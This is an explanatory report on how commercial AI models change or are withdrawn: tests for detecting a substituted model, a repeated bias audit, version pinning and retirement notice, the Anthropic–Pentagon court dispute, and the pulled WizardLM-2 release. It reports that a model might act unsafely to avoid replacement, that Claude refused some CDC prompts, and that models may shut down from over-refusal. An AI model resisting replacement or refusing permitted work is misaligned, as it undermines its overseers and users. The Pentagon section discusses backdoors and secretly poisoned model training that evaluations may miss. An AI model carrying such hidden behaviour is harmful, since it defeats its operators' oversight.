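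4. To see whether chance could explain the distance, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random batches and recompute it, many times over. If the real distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the sources differ.

In an invented example, the reference model answers yes to a yes-or-no question 90 percent of the time, and the service answers yes 50 percent of the time. Two answers count as similar if they match. Two answers from the reference model match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Two answers from the service match with probability 0.5, and an answer from each also match with probability 0.5. The distance is 0.82 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. If both answered yes 90 percent of the time, the distance would be 0.82 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.82 = 0.

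Gao and colleagues tried their test on models they had altered themselves, by compressing the weights or adding a hidden watermark to the text. With ten answers per prompt and the false alarm rate set at 5 percent, the median detection rate was 77.4 percent. The test was much weaker when the only change was storing the model's numbers at half the usual precision. It could often detect a small amount of extra training, even when the training was on computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

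In the summer of 2024 they tried it on 31 commercial services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost at most a dollar. Perplexity's services failed every test, and one of them differed from its advertised Llama model about as much as GPT-3.5 did. The researchers disclosed that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose services passed every test. They also published their code, so others can repeat the work.

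A failed test shows a difference, which may be harmless or even an improvement. On a set of coding problems, services that were further apart also tended to differ more in accuracy, but the relationship was only moderate.

The larger limit is that the test needs a reference copy of the model. Anyone can download Llama, but outsiders have no copy of GPT-5 or Claude. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the official service as its reference when it examined "shadow APIs", which are unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. It found that one reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions. It also notes that passing the test does not certify a reseller, since the test covers only the sampled answers.

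A tester can detect that the official provider has changed its own model only by comparing new answers with ones saved before the change. This comparison can't show whether a difference comes from new weights or a new filter, or which version the provider's safety report described.

A fault that affects few requests is also hard to catch this way. The distance is a squared quantity, so if a random fraction f of the answers comes from a faulty source, the distance is f² times what it would be if all of them did. For Anthropic's routing fault, f was 0.008 at first, so f² was 0.000064. In the worst hour, f was 0.16 and f² was about 0.026. A comparison of a few hundred answers would almost certainly have missed the fault in early August, and might well have missed it at its peak.

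Without statistics of this kind, testers can easily see a change that isn't there. Chishti and colleagues, who want businesses to test hosted models before relying on an update, ran 25 prompts by hand, three to five times each. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their checks one day and failed one the next. They thought this suggested a silent change in Anthropic's infrastructure, but with so few runs, ordinary randomness could explain the result just as well.

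### Reasons for not announcing a change

Providers have some good reasons to keep quiet about changes. If scammers find a way past a company's filter, a precise description of the fix shows them what to try next. Large services also change constantly, and customers would soon ignore a feed that reported every adjustment. Details of routing and precision can reveal to competitors what it costs to run a model. When Anthropic explained the 2025 faults, it said that it does not typically share so much about its infrastructure, a Passage Willison quoted with approval in *Anthropic*. Abraham and Bucknall add that companies also have less admirable motives, since disclosure rules would cost them money, expose them to more audits, and take away some of the freedom that silent updates give them.

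The argument from abuse is the strongest of these, but it mainly supports keeping the method secret. Scammers soon discover that a trick has stopped working, while a hospital may take weeks to discover that its assistant has begun to refuse questions about overdoses. A notice giving only the date the safety filter changed would help the hospital a great deal and the scammers very little. In some cases even the date could be a problem, such as when it might alert abusers whom the provider is quietly watching. Delaying publication would deal with most of these cases, and the component trigger allows for a delay, although Abraham and Bucknall do not say how long it should be.

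None of this seems to justify hiding which snapshot an alias points to, because that information gives an abuser almost no help. Seven of the nine providers do not publish it in one place.

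## A bias audit repeated after a year: what version pinning holds still

Customers who don't want the model behind an alias to change can request a dated snapshot instead. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tests how much this holds constant by repeating a September 2025 bias audit of commercial models a year later.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use AI in hiring to commission an independent bias audit, and they can rely on the result for up to a year. The rule assumes that the system will behave much the same throughout that year.

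### One pitch and 216 founders

Facchini, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich, chose venture capital as the test case. A model reads a pitch for an AI language-learning tool and a short profile of the founder, then decides whether to invest and how much, in euros. The founder's name signals a gender and one of six origins. The university is either prestigious (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or less prestigious (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). There are 216 combinations, and each model judged each one 25 times, which took 5,400 calls per model.

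The first round, on September 14, 2025, covered four models. By the following September, Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and Together AI, which Facchini had used to access DeepSeek-V3.1, had withdrawn that model from its on-demand service. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its original identifier, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. Facchini tested it again, along with a Claude model and successors to all four original models. In October 2026, Facchini ran six models on the original pitch and five new pitches, bringing the total to 248,400 calls.

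Every model tested on the original pitch gave more money to founders from the prestigious universities. Facchini doesn't call this unfair, since an investor might have good reasons to value such a degree. For the audit to work, the effect had to be large enough to measure twice.

Facchini compared the size of the gap over time using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts vary. In 2025 GPT-4.1 gave the elite founders €16,950 more on average, and the standard deviation was about €36,000, so d was 0.47. A year later the gap was €12,966 and d was 0.37, about four fifths of its 2025 value.

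Other effects changed more. In 2025 founders with French names had an advantage of 0.30 over those with white American names, and in 2026 they had none. The penalty for having attended a Chinese university shrank by 60 percent, and the penalty for a British one by 79 percent. When Facchini tested all nine effects together, the difference between the two years had a p-value of 0.005. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a difference at least that large about once in 200 tries.

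The successor models also favored elite founders, but not always in the same way. DeepSeek's old model funded elite founders at a rate 7 percentage points higher than others and gave the ones it funded €30,435 more. With the new model, the gap in funding rates grew to 33 points, while the gap in amounts fell to €9,403. A regulator who looked only at the amounts would have thought the bias had shrunk by about two thirds.

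Whether the gap grew or shrank in Mistral's newer model depends on the measure. In euros, it fell from €24,084 to €19,691, but the effect size d rose from 0.23 to 0.51 because the new model's amounts varied much less.

### Two kinds of drift

Facchini uses "version drift" for cases where the model behind a name stays the same but the provider changes how it delivers that model, for instance through new serving software, a different safety filter or new default settings. Product drift occurs when the provider removes or replaces the model behind the name.

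Gemini 3.7 Flash was an example of product drift during the study. Google released it on August 13, 2026, and on October 8 began sending every request for gemini-3.7-flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because the name gemini-3.7-flash contains a version number, a customer could easily have taken it for a pin.

The redirect kept customers' programs working. Anthropic and Mistral instead let requests for a retired model fail with an error. An error can suddenly stop a product from working if its owner missed the notice, but it also makes the change impossible to overlook. With a redirect, a business can go on citing an audit of a model it no longer uses. For high-stakes uses such as hiring, the error seems better, provided the customer gets a proper warning first.

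Facchini thinks the GPT-4.1 result is probably version drift but does not claim to have proved it. The answers alone aren't enough to tell whether OpenAI changed how it served the model or replaced the model without announcing it.

### What else could explain the difference

The prompts cannot be the cause, because Facchini kept the files from both years, and they are byte-for-byte identical. But the program that sent them changed slightly. In 2026 it began retrying failed calls and recording the name of the model that answered. Facchini also left most settings at OpenAI's defaults. If OpenAI changed a default during the year, the service changed, but GPT-4.1 itself may not have.

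The evidence from 2025 also has a gap. The program didn't record which model answered, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far, so the only evidence that GPT-4.1 gave the first set of answers is the code Facchini ran that day. The code is also the main evidence for the other three models, but billing records support it.

Chance is harder to rule out. Facchini ran GPT-4.1 in September 2025, in September 2026 and again five weeks later. The last two runs gave almost the same premium for elite education, 0.37 and 0.38, which suggests that the model is fairly steady. But the premium changed a lot over those five weeks for other models whose names stayed the same, rising from 0.71 to 0.88 for Claude Fable 5.1 and falling from 0.34 to 0.17 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-5.6 premium had also drifted from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single run in September. Facchini points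 out that GPT-4.1's premium changed ten times as much over the year as over the five weeks. That ratio is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the five-week change was only about 0.01, so even a small change over the year would produce a large ratio.

The statistics also leave some doubt. The 5,400 calls in a run reuse 36 founder names, and a model may respond unusually to a particular name, so the calls are not independent evidence. When Facchini allowed for this and for the nine comparisons, no single effect had changed significantly, not even the French one. Only the joint test of all nine showed a significant change, and with so few names, the standard formula for such a test tends to give significant results too often.

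The service behind GPT-4.1's dated name therefore probably changed during the year. Repeating the test on several days in each year would have removed much of the doubt, and Facchini recommends that future audits alternate between models and dates. The more important result, which doesn't depend on statistics, is that three of the four models were no longer available where Facchini had tested them. Customers using the same services could not have kept those models, even by pinning a version.

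Facchini concludes that an audit should cover a whole family of models, because the bias persists when individual models are replaced. The evidence for this is good for the elite-university premium, which was positive in all 16 runs on the original pitch and statistically clear in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch across the six pitches. But Facchini chose this bias because it was large and common to all the models. The advantage for French names seems to have disappeared within one model in a year, so an auditor cannot assume that every bias will last.

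### What a pinned name leaves free

Pinning a version fixes which snapshot the customer requests and normally which weights produce the output. Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy* states that models in general release receive no silent updates, but that customers who use an alias may see changes in behavior and price. Facchini read the public documents of six companies in October 2026 and found that Anthropic made the firmest promise about fixed versions, but that the promise did not cover the servers, routing, safety filters or default settings. OpenAI says in its documents that it changes its server configuration a few times a year and that the same model may then give different output.

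Some of the provider's freedom to change the system around a pinned model is useful. On July 1, 2026, Anthropic put its Fable 5 model back into service with the same weights and a new safety filter, so customers who had pinned Fable 5 got the new protection without switching versions. If a pin froze the filter too, the provider could close a newly discovered hole for those customers only by withdrawing the model.

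Providers can also change which settings a customer may send with a request. Temperature controls how much a model varies its answers, and Facchini set it to 0.7 where the provider allowed. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, rejects any request that sets a temperature. Customers can still set one on older models by pinning an earlier API version as well as the model.

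### How much notice customers get

Pinning ends when the provider retires the snapshot. Providers call a model deprecated once they announce its retirement, and the notice period runs from then until requests stop working. OpenAI promises at least six months for models in general release, three for specialized variants and as little as two weeks for previews. Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose Bedrock service hosts other companies' models, sets its own dates. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* promises at least six months for models it launched before September 7, 2026. For later ones, AWS's *Model lifecycle* gives either six months or 45 days, depending on the model.

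| Company | Stated notice for models in general release | Notice in a recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61 days |
| Google | none | Gemini 2.0 Flash: about 3½ months |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
| AWS | 6 months, or 45 days for some newer models | Claude Sonnet 4: 6 months |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice promised in their policies before retiring the models Facchini had audited. OpenAI allows itself a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but Facchini found no reason given for GPT-4.1. OpenAI gave more notice for GPT-5, announcing on June 11, 2026, that it would retire the model on December 11. Anthropic promises much less notice, 60 days, and has kept to that in its recent retirements. It also publishes a tentative earliest retirement date for each active model,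 usually a year after release, which may help a customer plan an annual audit more than the 60 days' notice does.

Facchini found these periods only in documentation, which a company can edit at any time. None of the public contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay available or unchanged, though large customers may have negotiated private terms.

The same model can also have several retirement dates. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 from its own service on June 15, 2026, but Amazon kept it until October 14. GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, dropped GPT-4.1 on June 1, 2026, according to GitHub's *GPT-4.1 deprecated* (2026). Under Microsoft's schedule from mid-2026, the April 2025 snapshot of GPT-4.1 leaves its ordinary cloud on October 14, three months before OpenAI's shutdown date of January 14, 2027. Microsoft's separate cloud for US government customers is due to keep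 the snapshot until October 14, 2027. A customer needs to check both the host's date and the maker's, because the host may retire the model first.

A long guaranteed notice period with no exceptions could contractually bind a provider to keep serving a model after discovering a dangerous fault in it. Microsoft avoids this by reserving the right to retire a model early if it turns out to have a security or compliance problem.

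### A gate before adoption

A notice period gives customers time to test the replacement. *Test Before You Deploy*, by Chishti and colleagues, describes how a business could organize this testing.

1. The business writes down what the model must do, in terms it can measure. The researchers call this a production contract, although it binds only the business itself.
2. It groups its test prompts by the kind of harm a failure would cause and runs each prompt several times. It also records the model's name and the time of each run.
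3. It scores each group separately and compares the score with the written requirement.
4. If any group falls short, a gate holds back the update until someone has reviewed it. The business may then rewrite its prompts, change its workflow or fall back on another model before testing again.

One example is an assistant that writes code for a company's servers. Database code must pass more than 95 percent of its tests, including some mandatory ones. Every answer in JSON, a strict format that other programs read, must be valid. The security tests allow no violations. Scoring each group of tests separately matters because a new model may write better code overall and still break the JSON format that a billing system depends on.

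Nobody has yet shown that the whole scheme works in a real business. Chishti and colleagues ran only a small manual trial, which covered seven Claude models and ran each prompt at most five times. Code for databases and logins stayed stable across models, but tasks that required JSON often failed. Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra data. A gate should catch faults like these. But the researchers used Claude's website, which does not show exact versions, whereas a business would normally use the API. They also describe their thresholds as intuitive and leave the question of how many runs a decision needs to later work.

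Five runs are too few to test a strict requirement. If a model breaks the JSON format in one answer out of ten, the chance that five answers in a row are all valid is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so the gate would usually let through a model that fails often in daily use. With 50 runs, the chance falls to about half a percent. But perfect compliance becomes harder to meet as the number of runs grows. A model that makes this mistake once in a hundred answers would fail a test of 100 answers 63 percent of the time. The business has to decide what failure rate it can accept, and then run enough tests to tell that rate from a worse one.

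The gate can hold back a change only if the change takes effect when the customer adopts it, as in a move from one pinned snapshot to another. Under an alias, or when the provider alters a filter or a server, the new behavior is already in use before anyone can test it, and the customer can only switch to a fallback. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, therefore recommend running the tests continuously and not only before a release. They work for Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, so they have an interest in selling such work, but Facchini's results support the advice. Facchini also recommends that customers repeat their bias audits whenever a provider announces a retirement or a redirect, and wants every API response labeled with the version that produced it.

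A gate cannot delay a replacement forever either. If the new model fails the gate in December and the supplier shuts down the old one in January, the business must repair its prompts, find another supplier or do without.

### What it costs to stay

A customer who stays on an old snapshot keeps its faults. Anyone who pinned the March 2023 version of GPT-4 missed the June version's stronger resistance to jailbreaks, but switching to the June version would also have meant accepting a change in code format that broke some programs. Developers of ordinary software sometimes send a security fix to several old versions at once, but training a language model further to fix one fault can change its other behavior, and the result would no longer be the snapshot the customer had pinned.

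Old versions also take up expensive hardware. A model answers quickly only if its weights are already in the memory of specialized chips, so a provider has to reserve chips for each version, however few people use it. If one copy needs eight chips, keeping 20 old versions ready would occupy 160 chips before anyone sent a request. In early December 2026 Anthropic listed 16 active model names, and it says it retires older models because it needs the capacity. Google cited capacity in September 2026 when it limited its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users. In a notice about other API models, OpenAI gave reliability and simpler model selection as its reasons, as *Deprecation notice* records.

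Some hosts pass the cost of running old models on to customers. Amazon lets existing customers stay on certain old models for at least three more months, at a price set by the model's maker. From December 2025, the price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was $6 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $30 per million output tokens, according to the guide *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*. That was twice the model's launch price. Higher prices seem a reasonable way to separate customers who need more time from those who have put off moving, though they are hardest on small organizations with little money for retesting.

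Providers publish little about how long businesses stay on old models. Amazon kept Claude 3 Haiku, a model from March 2024, in its Canadian data centers until November 27, 2026, which suggests that some customers still wanted it after more than two and a half years. According to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users were choosing GPT-4o on a given day by January 2026. That may be a poor measure of how many people wanted to keep it, because only paying customers could still select it.

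### Users who did not want the replacement

OpenAI had already tried to remove GPT-4o once, in August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and withdrew the older model from ChatGPT. Some paying users protested that they needed more time to move their creative work and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style, so OpenAI brought it back. It has since said that this feedback shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led it to offer more control over how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds.

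On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. According to OpenAI's help pages, organizations with business, enterprise or education accounts kept the model until April 3 in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers tailor for themselves. Developers can call two dated snapshots of GPT-4o through the API until January 14, 2027, 11 months after its removal from ChatGPT.

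OpenAI had tried to make this model less flattering in the spring of 2025. VentureBeat reported one critic's view that the campaign to save GPT-4o was part of the problem, because the model had become so good at catering to people's preferences that they resisted its retirement. This is probably partly true, given how well flattery had scored in OpenAI's own tests. But it does not account for everyone who protested. A writer who has spent months learning how to get good drafts out of one model loses something when it disappears, whether or not it flatters. We can't tell from the complaints alone how many people protested for each reason.

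OpenAI took six months longer than it first intended to remove GPT-4o because people had come to depend on it. If OpenAI had been withdrawing the model because of a serious danger, giving in to users would have left them exposed to that danger for another six months.

Making GPT-5 the default while leaving GPT-4o as an option was a sensible compromise, because GPT-4o had critics but wasn't an emergency. Most people moved without having to do anything, and those who cared got time to adjust. OpenAI gave more warning before some later retirements from ChatGPT. In May 2026 it gave 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 for GPT-4.5, according to its release notes.

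### Keeping the weights of retired models

Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models does harm. Users lose models they value, and researchers can no longer compare old models with new ones. The company also says that a model might act unsafely to avoid being replaced, and that retirement might harm the models' welfare, if they have any. It has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic also interviews it about its development and use and keeps a record of the answers.

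Storing the weights costs far less than serving them, because they can sit on ordinary disks instead of occupying chips. Keeping them also makes retirement reversible. If researchers discover in 2028 that a retired model had a hidden fault, Anthropic could load it again and investigate. The company hopes to make past models publicly available again but has set no date.

Until it does, the promise is of little use to customers or outside auditors, who cannot call a model that exists only in storage. OpenAI offers some developers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and Amazon allows private arrangements with a model's maker, but both depend on the company's agreement. An auditor can repeat Facchini's test on DeepSeek-V3.1 without anyone's agreement, because DeepSeek published the weights. But the results would describe the auditor's own copy, and could still differ from those of the service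 that Facchini tested in 2025.

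## Claude on Pentagon networks: a copy the maker cannot change

A customer can pin a model's version, but for full control over changes, it can run the model on systems that the maker cannot reach. The US Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, has used Claude this way since March 2025. A year later, the department and Anthropic were in court, partly over whether the company could still interfere with the model.

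The dispute began over Anthropic's contract terms, which barred the department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its other limits but refused to drop these two by his deadline of February 27. That day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from its systems. He signed two designations in early March, one under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and the other under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (Anthropic, 2026), and the company had to challenge them in separate courts.

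### The fear of a switch in Anthropic's hands

Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, gave the department's reasons in a memorandum dated March 2. Judge Rita Lin quoted its main passages in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Michael wrote that if Anthropic felt the military had crossed one of the company's limits, it might disable Claude or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned of drift, meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Because nobody can fully trace how such a model reaches its answers, he argued, the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

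Michael had in mind an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the designations, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

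Michael also said that, in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic had expected the department to call for permission in real time whenever it needed an exception to one of the two limits. If that is accurate, it is the strongest part of the Pentagon's case, because commanders would not want to wait for a supplier to answer. But the call would have been a contractual duty, and Claude would have kept working whether or not anyone made it.

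The fear of a shutdown is reasonable for a model that Anthropic hosts itself. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) describes how the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable three days after the company released it in June. Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners, so it shut off access for everyone. A customer in the middle of important work would have lost the model through no fault of its own.

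### What Anthropic can reach

The department instead uses Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national security customers. Once Anthropic has supplied a model to the department or one of its main contractors, it cannot access the model, alter it, shut it down or see the prompts. A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the program cannot block a request or affect an answer.

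The deployed model is also static, so it does not degrade or change on its own. This rules out drift in the sense Michael meant, because no new data from Anthropic reaches the copy in use. The model can still become less useful as the world changes. For example, its knowledge of foreign armies stops at the date of its training unless users supply newer documents.

Anthropic cannot send Claude Gov a small patch, as it could with ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which replaces the old one entirely. Before the new model goes into use, the department and the cloud companies that host it run security tests and evaluate it. The evaluators give it prompts that imitate real work, then compare its behavior with baseline results from models and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise this evaluation and only responds to the department's feedback and requests.

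This account comes from court declarations filed by Anthropic from two of its executives, its chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. Anthropic benefits from describing its access as narrow. But the department controls the systems and could have contradicted the executives, and it offered no evidence that Anthropic had any way in. It mentioned an audit of its existing Anthropic software for intrusions but did not claim to have found any. Its lawyers also relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing.

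The same facts help explain why Anthropic fought so hard over two contract clauses. It can detect some forbidden uses on its commercial service and step in, but on the department's systems it could neither enforce the limits nor detect violations, so a written promise was its only protection.

### From the running model to the next one

The government soon changed its argument. In a declaration of March 17, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In another declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk in model updates. Government lawyers then told Judge Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box AI model. Lin concluded that the government had backed away from the main part of its risk assessment,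 which had relied on Anthropic having backdoor access.

The lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version by secretly training it to follow the company's moral and policy judgments before handing it over. This is a better technical argument than the earlier one, because isolation protects the department only from what Anthropic does after delivery. A valid signature would not reveal tampering during training.

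The department tests the model with prompts, including the scenarios in which it intends to use it. These tests should show whether the model does the work badly or refuses too much of it, but they would be much less likely to reveal hidden behavior that only a rare trigger sets off.

Lin did not have to decide how much the tests would miss, because the government gave her no evidence that they were inadequate and did not dispute that the department controls when a new model goes into use. A danger that could arrive only in a future version, which the department could refuse, did not justify acting without giving Anthropic a hearing. She also observed that many vendors of defense software could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, so the department's remaining objection to Anthropic in particular was that it did not trust the company.

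Michael's conduct is hard to explain if poisoning was the real worry. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract language. A contract would not have stopped a determined saboteur. Excluding Anthropic also does not remove the technical problem, because the department cannot see inside a replacement supplier's model either.

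### Two courts and two laws

On August 27, Lin ruled that the designation under section 3252 was unlawful. That law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as covering secret acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She also found that:

- the government had punished the company for protected speech;
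- it had given Anthropic no proper chance to respond beforehand;
- Hegseth had not seriously considered less drastic measures, although the law required him to.

She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional authority and left the department free to stop using Claude through ordinary purchasing decisions.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a fair reason for the department to choose another supplier, which Lin's ruling allows, but a weaker reason to call the current one a potential saboteur. The only control the supplier had reserved was a contract term that the department had accepted for two years.

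The challenge to the other designation went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while the case continued, and on September 25 it upheld it by two votes to one, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas that Judge Neomi Rao joined. The law at issue, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. Among other things, it covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean decline to grant or allow. Neither definition requires a bad motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic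 does it".

Anthropic had told the court that it has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". Katsas answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior through the training of each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". In other words, the department could prevent changes by Anthropic by refusing all new versions, but its AI would soon be out of date.

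Katsas and Rao had raised the problem of opacity at the hearing on May 19. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Katsas said the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" and that Rao called it "a fundamental black box". In the opinion, Katsas also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters story in the New York Post.

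A model could fail in that way without a kill switch. If training has made it too ready to refuse, it can stop mid-task without anyone at Anthropic intervening. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a milder version of this problem in 2025, when its copy of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which Anthropic had not adapted for government work. Nothing in the court record suggests that Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously. But an accidental refusal can do as much damage as a deliberate one, so Katsas's concern does not depend on distrusting Anthropic.

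But his reasoning applies to nearly every supplier, because any company that sells a closed model shapes its behavior in training, and most train their models to refuse something. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, saw a similar problem with contracts. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law covers deceptive and subversive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* wrongly says she argued that Anthropic fell within the definition.

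CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, shares her view. It warns that the ruling treats open licensing terms as hostile acts.

The two rulings conflict only in part. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law she applied, and Anthropic can be a supply chain risk under one law's definition but not the other's. The courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin found that it was retaliating for Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that it excluded Claude because Anthropic had refused a contract term the department considered essential.

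On October 13, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, and the designation remains in effect in the meantime. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, noting that it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

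### What isolation costs

Whatever the courts decide, Anthropic's inability to reach the department's copies has both a benefit and a drawback. The company's staff cannot disable the copies, on principle or by mistake, and neither can an intruder who takes over its systems. The faults that Anthropic introduced into Claude Code in the spring of 2026 would not have spread to a static model on a separate network. But Anthropic cannot send a quick correction either. When it learned of the refusals at the CDC, it worked with its partners and the government to resolve them. Permanently fixing a fault in a deployed Claude Gov model requires a new model.

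A faulty copy could stay in use for months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic finishes a new model every four months and the department takes two months to test and approve it. If someone finds a fault at a random time, the department would wait about four months on average for a corrected model, two for its release and two for approval. The wait would be almost six months at worst, or longer if the fault is found too late to fix in the next model. On its own service, Anthropic took four days to remove the system prompt line that had made Claude Code worse.

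During those months, the department can forbid the use that causes trouble, assign a person to check the answers, or take the model out of service. If it has kept the previous version, it may be able to switch back without asking anyone. It still depends on Anthropic to repair the weights.

Faults are also harder to discover. In 2025, Anthropic missed some of its worst bugs until users complained in detail. It cannot see what military users ask or how Claude replies, so it learns of a problem only if the department reports it. Reporting may be slow when the problem arises in a secret operation, although Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance should allow some of its staff to examine such cases.

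O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep control of access, and this arrangement also does the opposite. If Anthropic discovered a serious hidden fault in a Claude Gov model, it could warn the department but could not act itself. Whether that is better depends on who is more likely to make a bad decision. A military has good reasons not to let a private company switch off its tools during a war, but it may also be the customer least willing to give up a useful model when the maker becomes worried about it.

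Katsas is right that isolation does not end the department's dependence on Anthropic. The department can safely refuse one new version, but each further refusal does more harm because its old model falls further behind the ones that other countries use. Isolation does make the dependence easier to manage. Unlike a customer who follows an alias, the department faces a change only when a new model arrives, and it can then take its time to test the model and refuse it.

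Leaving a supplier takes time as well. Hegseth called Anthropic a risk to national security and, in the same announcement, required it to keep providing its services for up to six months. The department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Those periods seem long if the threat is urgent, but they are realistic for software that people have built into their work.

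The department therefore has to be good at testing. It could keep approved models from several suppliers, so that refusing one new version would not leave it with an obsolete system. Its testers could use scenarios the supplier has never seen and, if the supplier agrees to give them access, examine the model's internal activity as well as its answers. This would take a good deal of money and skilled labor. The department would need such testing even with a supplier it trusted completely, because a supplier can unknowingly deliver a model with a hidden fault.

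## WizardLM-2 and other open-weight releases: models that cannot be recalled

Anthropic cannot reach the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's networks, but it knows who has them and can tell that customer about a fault. A developer that publishes a model's weights usually doesn't know who has them. Microsoft was in this position in April 2024, when one of its research teams released the model WizardLM-2 and took it down within hours.

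### A missed test

A Beijing-based team at Microsoft Research Asia made WizardLM-2. The team built the largest version by further training an open model from Mistral, and reported that people comparing answers rated it only slightly below a recent version of GPT-4. Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, a page for a surviving copy, preserves the original description and lists the license as Apache 2.0. That license lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the files, and the maker cannot later revoke it.

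Accounts of the release date differ by a day. The original description is dated Monday, April 15, and *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, from OctoAI, a company that hosted open models, also gives Monday. The Information's report, as relayed in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, gives Tuesday. The team's apology on X, which Android Authority reproduced, is dated Tuesday, April 16, so the report may have merged the release and the apology.

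The team posted the same apology on its Hugging Face page, *WizardLM*. It said it had "accidentally missed" a required step, "toxicity testing", and would release the model again as soon as the test was done. An employee told The Information that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication, and that the board tested whether a model would create violent or disturbing content, for example.

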